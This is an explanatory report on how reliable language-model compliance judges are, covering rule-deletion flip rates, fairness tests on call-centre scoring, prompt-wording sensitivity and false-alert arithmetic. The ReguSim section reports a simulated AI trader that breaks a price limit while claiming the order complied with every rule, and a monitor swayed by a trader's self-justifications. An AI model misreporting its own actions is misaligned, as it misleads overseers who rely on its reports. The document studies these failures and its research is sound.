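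The study measured the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when the rule is edited. It tested four general-purpose models and Llama Guard 3, a guard model (one built to screen conversations for unsafe content).

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with the rule deleted | Flips after deletion | Flips after swap | Flips after negation | Flips overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
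| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The general-purpose models were nearly as accurate without the rule as with it, and two were slightly more accurate without it. They changed 5% to 12% of their verdicts when the rule was deleted or swapped for one on another subject. A judge that applied only the rule in its prompt would have changed roughly half, because about half the cases were violations and most of these would no longer break any rule in the prompt.

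Llama Guard failed in a different way, by answering "compliant" about 98.5% of the time. That gives an accuracy of around 50% when half the cases are violations, and it means the verdicts could rarely flip. The researchers had to put each regulation into a part of the prompt designed for one of the model's 14 categories of unsafe content, such as violent crime, so the result is little evidence of how well Llama Guard detects the content it was built to detect. But it does give firms a good reason to test a ready-made safety filter before using it to check compliance with regulations.

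### Cases where the model needs the rule

The cases may partly explain the low flip rates. If a description says that a clinic sold patients' records without telling them, a model can guess the answer without the text of a privacy law. The same model might still read the rule carefully in a harder case.

To check this, Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts on them, compared with 8% to 12% on the full set. For Llama Guard, it changed all 49 verdicts. The researchers conclude that models follow the rule closely when they need it.

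However, the researchers selected these cases because the verdict had already changed once, when they deleted the rule. A swap also removes the original rule, so it isn't surprising that most verdicts changed again. The researchers calculated how often the verdicts in this subset would flip if the answers before and after the swap were unrelated. This expected rate was 67% to 72% for the general-purpose models, and only Llama 3.1 8B clearly flipped more often than its expected rate. For Llama Guard, the expected rate was 100%. Its 49 cases were almost certainly rare ones where it had found a violation, and it returned to its usual answer of "compliant" when the rule was removed.

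Negating a rule is a harder test, because the subject stays the same and the model has to detect that the requirement is reversed. On the selected cases, negation changed only 33% to 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, so these models may respond more to the presence of a relevant rule than to what it requires. But the percentages come from just 31 to 53 cases per model, and some negated regulations make little sense. A model given a rule that companies "must not" protect personal data may reasonably treat it as a typo.

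The prompt also cut every rule off after 300 characters, or about 50 words. Many legal provisions take longer than that to reach the part that decides a case, so the models may not have received it. In a separate experiment, Sadhu and colleagues supplied the full rule and told the models to copy out the most relevant clause before answering. This made no model significantly more accurate on the cases where the verdict hadn't changed after any edit, and Qwen2.5's accuracy on them fell by 2.8 percentage points. But the two Llama models were already right on about 92% of those cases, so they had little room to improve. The researchers didn't measure whether the full text made the verdicts depend more on the rule, which is what a firm would want to know.

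Flip rates also vary with the material. On ContractNLI, a set of questions about whether a contract supports or contradicts a given statement, the edits changed 31.8% of Llama 3.3's verdicts, about four times the rate on the regulatory cases. The model was 78.6% accurate on these questions. Their answers depend on the exact statement, so a general sense of right and wrong helps much less. The flip rate was 25.5% on a set of tax and privacy-policy questions, but the model's accuracy there was no better than chance, so some of those flips were probably just changes in its guesses.

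Sadhu and colleagues also examined the numbers that the four general-purpose models compute internally. They found a pattern that distinguishes compliant cases from violations, and measured how much each edit changed the pattern's strength. The average change was only 13% to 23% of the usual strength. This suggests that the rule had little influence even before the model produced its answer, although the model could have stored information about the rule elsewhere.

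All five models date from 2024 and had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so the exact flip rates don't carry over to current systems. The important finding for a firm is that a judge can be about 90% accurate on a test that hardly requires the rule. The firm can't use a vendor's accuracy figure from such a test to predict how the judge will perform when the firm rewrites its refund policy.

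Even a model that reads a rule closely has to rely on something else when the rule doesn't settle a point. In tests by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, most models graded like the lenient examiners on the point that the Thai regulation left open, and the regulation's text can't explain why. Deleting or swapping a rule wouldn't reveal this kind of influence, because a model can respond to everything in the rule and still fill its gaps with its own assumptions.

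### Hints and explanations in trading records

Newer models also rely on things other than the rule. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a simulated financial market in September and October 2026. The models acted sometimes as traders who had to follow rules and sometimes as monitors who checked trades and orders.

The researchers removed the rules only for a trader, and only with an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rules differed between simulated markets. For example, one market banned selling shares on the day of purchase, while another allowed it. The share of the model's orders that broke a rule rose from 10.0% with the rules in its prompt to 21.7% without them. The text made a difference, although the model was choosing its own actions, not judging someone else's. This may be because a trader can't guess from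 common sense which rules apply in a given market.

A model can also cite a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. In one session, the trader noted that a share price had risen 15.4%, above the 10% daily limit. It tried to sell at that price anyway, and wrote that the order complied with every regulation. So when a compliance judge's justification cites the right rule, a reviewer can't assume that the verdict follows from that rule.

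As monitors, the models had to decide whether a marked trade was part of a manipulation scheme. In wash trading, for example, the same party buys and sells similar quantities to create the appearance of activity. In spoofing, someone places large orders and cancels them before they go through. The prompt described five schemes and showed the marked trade with up to four trades on either side. Half of the 900 marked trades were manipulative.

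In the original data, the account names hinted at the accounts' roles. Luo and colleagues replaced them with neutral names and left the trades unchanged. F1 fell by 8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 10 for Kimi K3, 13.5 for Claude Fable and 18 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The monitors' earlier scores had depended partly on hints that real manipulators don't put in their account names.

The drops may be larger or smaller on other tasks. Some of the correct answers depended on facts that the monitor couldn't see, such as when a simulated trading period ended, and the names may have made up for the missing evidence. The correct answers also came from the program that generated the trades, not from a regulator or court.

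In another experiment, the monitors reviewed 256 orders from a simulated trader, half of which broke one of the market's constraints. When Claude Fable received the rules, the order and the state of the market and the account, it wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders. When it also received the trader's explanation, it wrongly approved 19, even though the researchers had told it not to treat the explanation as authoritative. When they then told it to check the order and the trader's claims against the account's figures, it wrongly approved only 2. It never rejected a good order in these conditions. For the other three models, neither the explanation nor the instruction to check had a clear effect.

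The extra mistakes were all on orders that the trader didn't have enough cash or shares to cover. Claude Fable wrongly approved 18 of these 32 orders with the explanation and 6 without it. No model approved an order that broke the daily price limit or the ban on same-day resale. The explanation seems to have made Claude Fable less careful with the account's figures, not less willing to enforce a trading rule.

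Records of people's conduct often include their own account of it. A call-centre agent may say "I've now completed all the security checks" after skipping one, and a trader may call an order routine in a message. The reassuring phrases in Sarkar's crypto promotions had a similar effect. A specific instruction to compare each claim with the rest of the record is easy to add to a prompt, but it clearly helped only one of the four models here.

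### Changing the person but not the conduct

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested whether language models' verdicts on call-centre agents change with facts that should make no difference. All three work at Observe.AI, which sells software for scoring calls. They had 18 models answer 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer, using 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries.

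The researchers made several versions of each transcript. In some, they changed the agent's name and pronouns, or inserted a few words of Spanish or a phrase such as "God bless". In others, they left the conversation unchanged and added a note at the top with the agent's past scores, job title or earlier feedback. They also varied how formal, polite or sympathetic the agent sounded. Claude 4 Sonnet checked that each rewritten transcript kept its original meaning, and people who reviewed the results agreed in at least 98% of cases.

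The flip rate here is the share of comparisons in which two versions of the same transcript receive different answers. If changing the agent's gender in 3,000 transcripts changes 180 answers, the flip rate is 6%. A low rate is good in this test but can be a sign of trouble in the tests that change the rule.

Averaged over all the changes, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Some of these flips would have happened anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently each time it runs. The researchers measured how often this happens by running the original transcripts more than once. The table gives averages over the 18 models.

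| Change to the transcript | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None (repeated run) | 3.8% |
| Name suggests another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name suggests another religion | 6.3% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Past scores | 9.0% |
| Name and speech suggest another religion | 9.2% |
| Description of the customer, such as "VIP" or "angry" | 9.6% |
| Name and speech suggest another ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Feedback from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

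Out of 100 answers, about 7 changed with the agent's gender and about 4 changed when nothing did, so more than half of the flips after a change of gender could be ordinary inconsistency. For coaching feedback, the figures are 16 and 4, a gap far too large to attribute to inconsistency. Claude 4 Sonnet, the steadiest model overall, had a flip rate of 1.3% on repeated runs and 5.4% after the changes.

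Repeating the same test can't detect this problem. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answers every time it ran on an unchanged transcript, yet it had the highest flip rate of all the models when details about the agent or the customer changed.

The effect of coaching feedback matters because supervisors often have such feedback on an agent. Suppose a supervisor wrote last month that an agent "needs more empathy". If the software includes that note when it scores today's call, the model may mark the agent down for a call it would otherwise have passed. The new mark then goes into the agent's record and can influence the next one. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues point out that scores can also affect pay and promotion.

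The flip rate counts changes from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes" equally, so it doesn't show who benefits. With a rate of 6.8% for gender, men and women could still receive the same marks on average. Even then, a verdict that depends on a name is wrong for the individual agent. To find out whether a group is at a disadvantage, a firm would have to count the changes in each direction separately.

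Some of the changes may also be relevant to particular questions. The researchers replaced "I understand" with a much more emotional apology, and 7.9% of answers changed. If the question was whether the agent showed empathy, the stronger apology might deserve a different answer. Describing a customer as angry might also matter if the question is whether the agent calmed the customer down. Names and feedback on earlier calls don't raise this difficulty.

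A more accurate model doesn't always have a lower flip rate. GPT-4o matched the human answers slightly more often than GPT-5 mini on its low-effort setting (83.2% against 81.2%), but its flip rate was higher (8.5% against 6.3%). GPT-4o mini was nearly as accurate as either, at 79.5%, but its flip rate was 10.9%. Larger models tended to have lower flip rates, though not always. Of Amazon's four Nova models, the largest had a flip rate of 6.9%, while the others were all around 10%.

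Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told the models explicitly to be fair, which helped only modestly. Leaving the information out is probably more effective. A firm can easily keep past scores and coaching notes out of the prompt and replace the agent's name with a neutral label. But it can't remove cues in how the agent speaks, because the model needs the agent's words to judge the call. Those cues to identity also had a larger effect than names. Changing a name alone raised the flip rate to around 6%, while adding a few words that suggested the agent's ethnicity or religion raised it to more than 9%.

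### Changing the wording but not the question

A verdict can also depend on the wording of the question. In the United States, judges often interpret a word in a law or contract according to its ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. Some have started to ask language models what that meaning is. Judge Kevin Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case that depended on whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline.

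In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give stable answers to such questions, using 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers "accessories" kept in a car, and an accident damages the driver's GPS device. The researchers asked 15 models whether the customer in each dispute was covered, phrasing the question in nine ways without changing the facts or the policy. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the customer was covered, and others offered two options in either order.

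Fifteen models judged each of 138 disputes nine times. In only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute did the model give the same judgment every time. For one version of Llama 70B, the share of customers it judged to be covered changed by 46 percentage points when the researchers asked it to agree that the customer was "not covered" instead of "covered".

The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the models look worse than they were. The test included GPT-2, from 2019, and three models that gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the basic version of the question. One of the nine phrasings asks whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same judgment for at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. That is fairly stable, but not stable enough for a judge whose verdict affects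 someone's pay.

The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 people about the same disputes. At best, GPT-4's answers predicted what most people thought in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, an artist fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks and the paint damages the walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her.

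Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could keep rewording the question until the model gives the answer they want. A compliance department could do something similar by accident if it adjusts a prompt until the verdicts on a few familiar calls look right. The resulting prompt may produce wrong verdicts on other calls.

Questions of interpretation can still have a right answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) examines contracts, where lawyers agree that the aim is to find the term the parties would have written. It reports that different legal actors and methods of interpretation can use the surrounding context to recover what the parties intended. A company knows what it meant by its house rules, so it can test several prompt wordings on cases it has already decided. It can hold back some of those cases to check the wording it chooses.

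The models that Purushothama and colleagues tested had little or no training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions, and newer models are probably more stable. Luo and colleagues provide some evidence on this from their trading monitors. They wrote two other versions of the monitor's prompt, which gave the same evidence and instructions in different words and a different order. One version lowered Claude Fable's F1 by 8.1 percentage points, and the other raised it by 1.9. GPT-6 Astra's F1 fell by 3.4 points with one version and showed no clear change with the other. Kimi K3's F1 showed no clear change with either.

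Two extra prompts are too few to establish how stable these models are in general, and the researchers changed the wording and the order together, so it isn't clear which mattered. An unchanged F1 also doesn't mean the verdicts stayed the same, as the experiment with Spotify's playlist requests showed. Kimi K3 could have cleared some trades it had previously flagged and flagged others it had cleared, with no effect on its score.

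## How often models flag people who broke no rule

If a judge flags a trade under one wording of its prompt and clears it under another, one verdict is wrong. If the flag is wrong, a trader may have to answer for a trade that broke no rule. Firms can report wrong flags as a share of compliant cases (the false-positive rate) or of all flags (the share of false alerts). In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, the false-positive rate was 5% and the share of false alerts was 75%, and the gap widens as violations become rarer. A third figure, alert volume, is the number of flags, right or wrong, that reach reviewers in a day.

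### The arithmetic of rare violations

One large financial institution scans about 5.5 million messages a day, according to A-Team Insight's *New White Paper*. Nobody knows how many of them break a rule, but if 300 do, or about one in 18,000, a judge with 90% recall flags 270 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 55,000 messages that break no rule. Only 270 of its roughly 55,270 alerts are then correct, a precision of about 0.5%.

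In a test with 500 violations and 500 compliant messages, the same judge would catch 450 of the violations and wrongly flag 5 of the compliant messages, for a precision of 99%.

In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When violations are this rare, 1 − b is almost exactly 1, so true and false alerts are equal in number when f is about rb. Here that is 0.9 × 300 / 5,500,000, or roughly 0.005%. If the judge wrongly flags more than about one in 20,000 compliant messages, most of its alerts will be false.

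The table keeps recall at 90% and changes only the false-positive rate. The last column assumes a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert and works eight hours a day.

| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | All alerts per day | Share of false alerts | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55,000 | 55,270 | 99.5% | 576 |
| 0.1% | 5,500 | 5,770 | 95% | 60 |
| 0.01% | 550 | 820 | 67% | 9 |
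| 0.005% | 275 | 545 | 50% | 6 |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about nine-tenths of the work of reviewing alerts. A manager who tracks only the share of alerts that are false would hardly notice, because that share falls only from 99.5% to 95%.

Ordinary tests are too small to show whether a judge is good enough for this job. If a judge wrongly flags none of 1,000 compliant messages, its real false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A rate of 0.3% would produce about 16,500 false alerts a day.

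The number of false alerts also depends on whether the judge checks single messages or whole conversations. Chat software counts a message every time someone presses enter, as one of A-Team Insight's interviewees pointed out, so a short exchange can produce hundreds of records. If the bank grouped its messages into conversations of 50, the judge would have 110,000 items to check instead of 5.5 million, and a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 1,100 false alerts. The rate might be higher for conversations, which give the judge more material to misread, but it would have to be 50 times higher to produce as many false alerts as checking each message.

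### Strict readings and rare violations

A judge that understands the rule could still produce the 55,000 false alerts by making occasional mistakes across millions of checks. Reading a rule too strictly is a different problem, and it would remain even if violations were common.

At the bank whose policy accepts a date of birth as proof of identity, a judge might wrongly require a second credential. If agents skipped the identity check on 20 of 1,000 calls and asked only for a date of birth on 300, the judge would flag all 320. Its false-positive rate would be 31%, and 94% of its alerts would be false. If agents skipped the check on 200 calls and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the share of false alerts would fall to 55%, but the judge would still flag 245 calls on which agents followed the policy.

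A compliance officer can often tell whether false alerts come from an overly strict reading of the rule or from the rarity of real violations by reading a few dozen of them. Alerts caused by a strict reading resemble each other, and rewriting one line of guidance may remove most of them. GPT-5 made this type of error on Yang and colleagues' simulated calls, where it required exact words. When rarity is the cause, the false alerts are more varied and include jokes, garbled transcripts and quotations from the news, so no single edit removes them. The firm then needs a model that makes fewer errors of every kind, or a narrower set of messages to check.

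The false-positive rate helps separate misread rules from rare violations because it doesn't depend on how common violations are. A rate of 31% on a random sample of compliant calls suggests that the model is misreading the rule, whereas a rate of 0.1% alongside 95% false alerts suggests that violations are rare. Both problems can occur together. At the bank, misreading the rule for one innocent message in a thousand would add 5,500 alerts a day.

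### False alerts on trading desks

A-Team interviewed senior compliance and technology executives at 16 firms, including investment banks, brokerages and hedge funds. Saifr, which sells compliance software, commissioned the research. The institution with 5.5 million daily messages raised alerts on 0.1% of them, or about 5,500 a day. Interviewees consistently put their firms' "false positive rates" above 90%, and some put them as high as 99%.

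The 90% figure must be the share of alerts that are false. If the large institution flagged 90% of the messages that broke no rule, it would raise almost five million false alerts a day. Its actual false-positive rate can't be much above 0.1%, since it flags only 0.1% of all messages. A language model with a false-positive rate of 1% would therefore raise about ten times as many alerts as the system it replaced, and reviewers and managers already spend 40% to 60% of their time on false alerts.

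Most of these alerts probably don't come from language models, since many of the firms relied on lexicons in systems that were five to ten years old. The 1LoD survey that Bacudo covered in September 2026 also includes both old and new technology. Shield, another surveillance vendor, paid for the survey. In it, 52% of firms called false positives a highly significant problem, a larger share than for any other problem, and 1LoD found no meaningful improvement since 2024. Banks had increased their spending on AI in the meantime, but the survey can't show whether the models failed to help or the banks hardly used them.

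Before-and-after figures for language models are scarce, and no regulator or named bank seems to have published any that include missed violations. One of A-Team's anonymous firms cut its alerts by 98%, from about 900,000 to 16,000, by tuning a language model. The value of that cut depends on how many of the 884,000 removed alerts were real violations. If 1% of the original alerts were real, all 9,000 could be among the 16,000 that remained. If 10% were real, the firm must have lost at least 74,000 of the 90,000, unless many of the alerts were duplicates.

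Shield's own figures, which Bacudo repeats, show about a third as many false alerts as older systems and about three times as many escalations worth acting on. Even if both figures are right, reviewers may not notice much difference in their work. If an older system produced 99 false alerts and 1 real one, the change would leave 33 false and 3 real, so 92% of the alerts would still be false.

Luo and colleagues measured current models more directly, though in a simulated market. Half of the marked trades in their test were manipulative, so we can estimate how many innocent trades each monitor flagged. The last column of the table shows what each monitor's precision would be if only 1% of trades were manipulative and its error rates stayed the same.

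| Monitor | Recall | Precision in the test | Innocent trades flagged (approx.) | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91.7% | 59.5% | 62% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% | 61.6% | 48% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | 62.6% | 42% | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable | 75.3% | 75.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Hand-written rules | 72.2% | 79.7% | 18% | 4% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 10% | 9% |

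Kimi K3 and Claude Fable had almost the same F1, 70.9% and 70.0%, but Kimi K3 flagged more than twice as many innocent trades. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, beat every language model, but the researchers trained it on 900 labelled trades and gave the language models no examples. A bank with past cases on file could do the same, so it has little reason to assume that a language model is the best tool for checking trades.

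The innocent trades in this test were harder to judge than most real ones. In one case, a trader bought 29 shares and sold 39 while someone else was repeatedly buying and selling blocks of 300. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged the small trader, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable did not. Few real trades happen alongside a scheme like that, so the models' false-positive rates would probably be much lower on an ordinary trading day.

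### Wrongful removals on social media

Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta removed less than 1% of this content, and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. The 0.1% figure is close to a false-positive rate, since nearly all content is compliant. But about one in ten removals was a mistake. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, gives Meta's counts as more than 36.5 million wrong flags on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to over 570,000 a day.

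Meta estimates precision by having people relabel samples of the content it has acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). This is much better than relying on complaints, because the samples include content from people who never complained. But the reviewers work for Meta and apply its reading of its own policies, so they can't reveal a misreading the whole company shares.

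Precision also doesn't measure the number of mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes that this number rises with the amount of enforcement even when precision stays the same. Software bugs can raise it too. Meta's rate of mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

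These figures cover older classifiers and human reviewers along with any language models, and Meta was only beginning to deploy its more advanced systems in March 2026, so the figures are more useful as a baseline for the new models than as a measurement of them. Meta reported in 2025 that language models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing automation and human review did, but it gave no error rates for that test.

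### Reversals on appeal

Appeals produce much higher figures. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform and then with an independent body. Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that tabulates the platforms' own reports, puts the share at 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

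TikTok says later checks found that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU were correct, Global Dating Insights reported. That can be true even if nearly half of appeals succeed, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people a platform flags.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. Half of the wronged users appeal, and so do 3% of the users whose posts broke a rule, which makes 25 valid appeals and about 29 invalid ones. If the platform decides them all correctly, it reverses 46% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all its removals were wrong. If 25% of the rule-breakers appeal instead of 3%, there are about 238 invalid appeals and the reversal rate falls to just under 10%, even though the platform's decisions are just as accurate.

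Something like this may explain part of the gap between TikTok and YouTube. According to the blog post, YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", nearly all the suspensions of this kind that large platforms reported. YouTube may receive far more hopeless appeals than TikTok, or it may be harder on people who complain, but the reversal rates can't be used to tell which.

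Comparing reversals with all removals is a better use of appeal data. TikTok removed about 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million of them (4.8%) after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If the reinstatements were justified, the true share of wrongful removals is probably higher, since some people whose videos broke no rule never appeal. In the EU, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without a person reviewing them first, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*.

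Differences in counting can also change the rates substantially. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports in *Report Appeals* that it approved 43% of user appeals and rejected 39%. The rest were duplicates, and excluding them raises the approval rate to 52%. In some approved appeals, the company may have only altered its decision rather than reversed it.

The out-of-court figures are the most distorted. The same blog post reports that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. It says this may be because stronger cases survive to this stage or because platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests a third reason, which is that platforms often lose by default. The centre is one of the independent bodies that hear these disputes, and it may decide for the user if a platform doesn't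 send the disputed content within 30 days. Between April 2025 and March 2026, 72% of its 10,285 decisions were defaults, mostly about suspended accounts. Platforms lost 88% of the time when defaults are included.

When the centre's staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. They overturned 52% of nearly 600 removals and 35% of fewer than 150 account suspensions. Unlike Meta's precision figures, these rates rest on an outside body's reading of each platform's policy. The cases come only from people who cared enough to take a dispute outside the platform, so they show that the platform's own process leaves many wrongful removals in place, but not how many there are in total.

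### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

Some AI judges are too strict because of how people labelled their training examples. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that when annotators record only plain facts and software applies the rule, the result is more violations than when annotators judge for themselves whether the rule was broken.

The researchers wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. One group of participants looked at a picture or comment and said whether each feature was present, without seeing any rule. If a participant found any of the three, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged each item.

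Both methods should logically give the same result, but the factual questions produced a higher share of "violation" labels in all four settings. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The gap remained when the researchers told the factual group the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. It was largest on contested items, such as a dog that only some people would call large.

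Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging violations because a mistake may harm the dog's owner, whereas a mistake about the dog's size only misdescribes the dog. The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of whether the rule was broken. The models trained on factual labels more often flagged violations where people saw none. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels did.

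The models in this study were small image and text classifiers. A general-purpose language model that works from a prompt hasn't learned from labels of this kind, so the finding matters more directly for judges that firms train in-house and for the test sets they use to approve a judge. If the labels in a test set come from factual questions, an overly strict judge will match them and appear accurate.

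Vendors advise writing scorecard questions that are easy to check, such as "Did the agent interrupt the customer?" rather than "Was the agent courteous?" But if the software marks every "yes" as a failure, it also penalises an agent who interrupted to stop a customer from reading out a full card number, which a supervisor would probably have excused.

Splitting a judgment into parts has a similar effect on current language models. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models whether an AI assistant's replies in 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models. They presented each rule on its own and then all 57 together. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the verdicts changed by more than chance would explain. In almost all of these cases, the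 models found fewer violations when the rules appeared together.

In one conversation, a user asked whether a 10-year-old could safely take melatonin to sleep. The assistant said it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given the whole set of rules.

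Liao and colleagues counted a model as inconsistent when its verdict on the whole set of rules didn't match its separate verdicts on each rule. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of the increase is probably because each added rule is another chance for error, which is also why whole calls are harder to get right than single answers. If a model wrongly finds a violation 2% of the time on each rule, and the errors are independent, 57 separate checks will produce at least one wrong flag in 68% of conversations that broke no rule.

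Mistakes in adding up verdicts can't explain the shift on individual rules, though. The models added up their verdicts almost perfectly when they had to give one for every rule in a single answer, so they must have interpreted the rules differently when given them together. Forcing them to go through the rules one by one made three of the six models more consistent with their separate verdicts and two less consistent. The test has no correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the models were too strict with single rules or too lenient with the full set. A firm that switches between checking rules separately and checking them together could get more or fewer flags under the same policy.

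### Judges that are too lenient

Other evidence shows models making the opposite error. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 120 invented excerpts of technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or screening job applicants. Three people with legal training rated how likely each excerpt was to comply with a given article of the EU's AI Act, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and the models did the same.

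OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts' median and 1.7% lower. On average, it was 0.74 points too generous, and GPT-4o was 0.46 points too generous. Five of the ten models were slightly too strict. GPT-5's average was nearly the same as the experts', and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.23 points stricter but agreed with them best overall. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking matters less than how much they differed, which means a firm can't assume that language models in general are strict or lenient.

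The instructions were already meant to discourage the models from simply agreeing with a document. When Marino and colleagues also told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", its average rating fell closer to the experts', but it agreed with them less on individual excerpts.

The experts varied more than the models did. One of the six rated excerpts 0.92 points lower on average than the others, and another rated them 0.60 points higher, so the same model could look lenient compared with the low rater and strict compared with the high one. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

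The leniency may also be partly due to the material. A company writes technical documentation to show that it complies, so the excerpts were written to persuade. Recorded calls and traders' messages contain less such persuasion, although agents and traders sometimes vouch for their own conduct.

### What fewer flags cost

The easiest way to reduce wrong flags is to flag less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* describes how the company began in early 2025 to focus its proactive enforcement on illegal content and severe violations, and to rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta said its mistakes in the United States fell by about half within a quarter, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Spam removals also fell by half, from 730 million to 366 million. A platform that removes half as much content with the same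 precision makes half as many mistakes, even though its judgments are no more accurate.

Social Media Today argued that the lower number of mistakes was misleading for this reason, and that more harmful content must be getting through. Meta's reply, in effect, was its figures on prevalence, an estimate of how much violating content users see, which it described as largely unchanged for most problem areas. Engadget's report focused on the exceptions, violent content and harassment. By the third quarter, prevalence had risen for nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trains reviewers, which affect how they label the samples used to estimate prevalence. If that is correct, the company's measure of missed violations changed when outsiders most needed it to stay the same.

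Appeals Centre Europe also hears complaints about content that platforms left up. It disagreed with the platform in 63% of more than 2,100 such cases, and in 70% of those about hate speech. People choose which posts to complain about, so these rates exaggerate the problem, as do the reversal rates for removals. Still, the same platforms wrongly remove some posts and wrongly keep others, and a change in overall strictness can't fix both errors.

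At the bank with 300 violations a day, a judge with 90% recall misses 30. If the bank requires stronger evidence before raising an alert and recall falls to 60%, the judge misses 120. The reviewers will notice the lighter workload, but nothing will show them that the judge is missing 90 more violations a day. A bank can estimate the judge's precision by checking a few hundred alerts, but to find one of the original 30 missed violations by reading cleared messages at random, someone would have to read about 180,000 messages on average.

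## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

Many judges can give a confidence with each verdict, such as 90%, that estimates how likely the verdict is to be right. If these estimates are reliable, a bank that can't read 180,000 cleared messages to find one missed violation can start with those cleared with the lowest confidence. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 verdicts given at 90% are correct.

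### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

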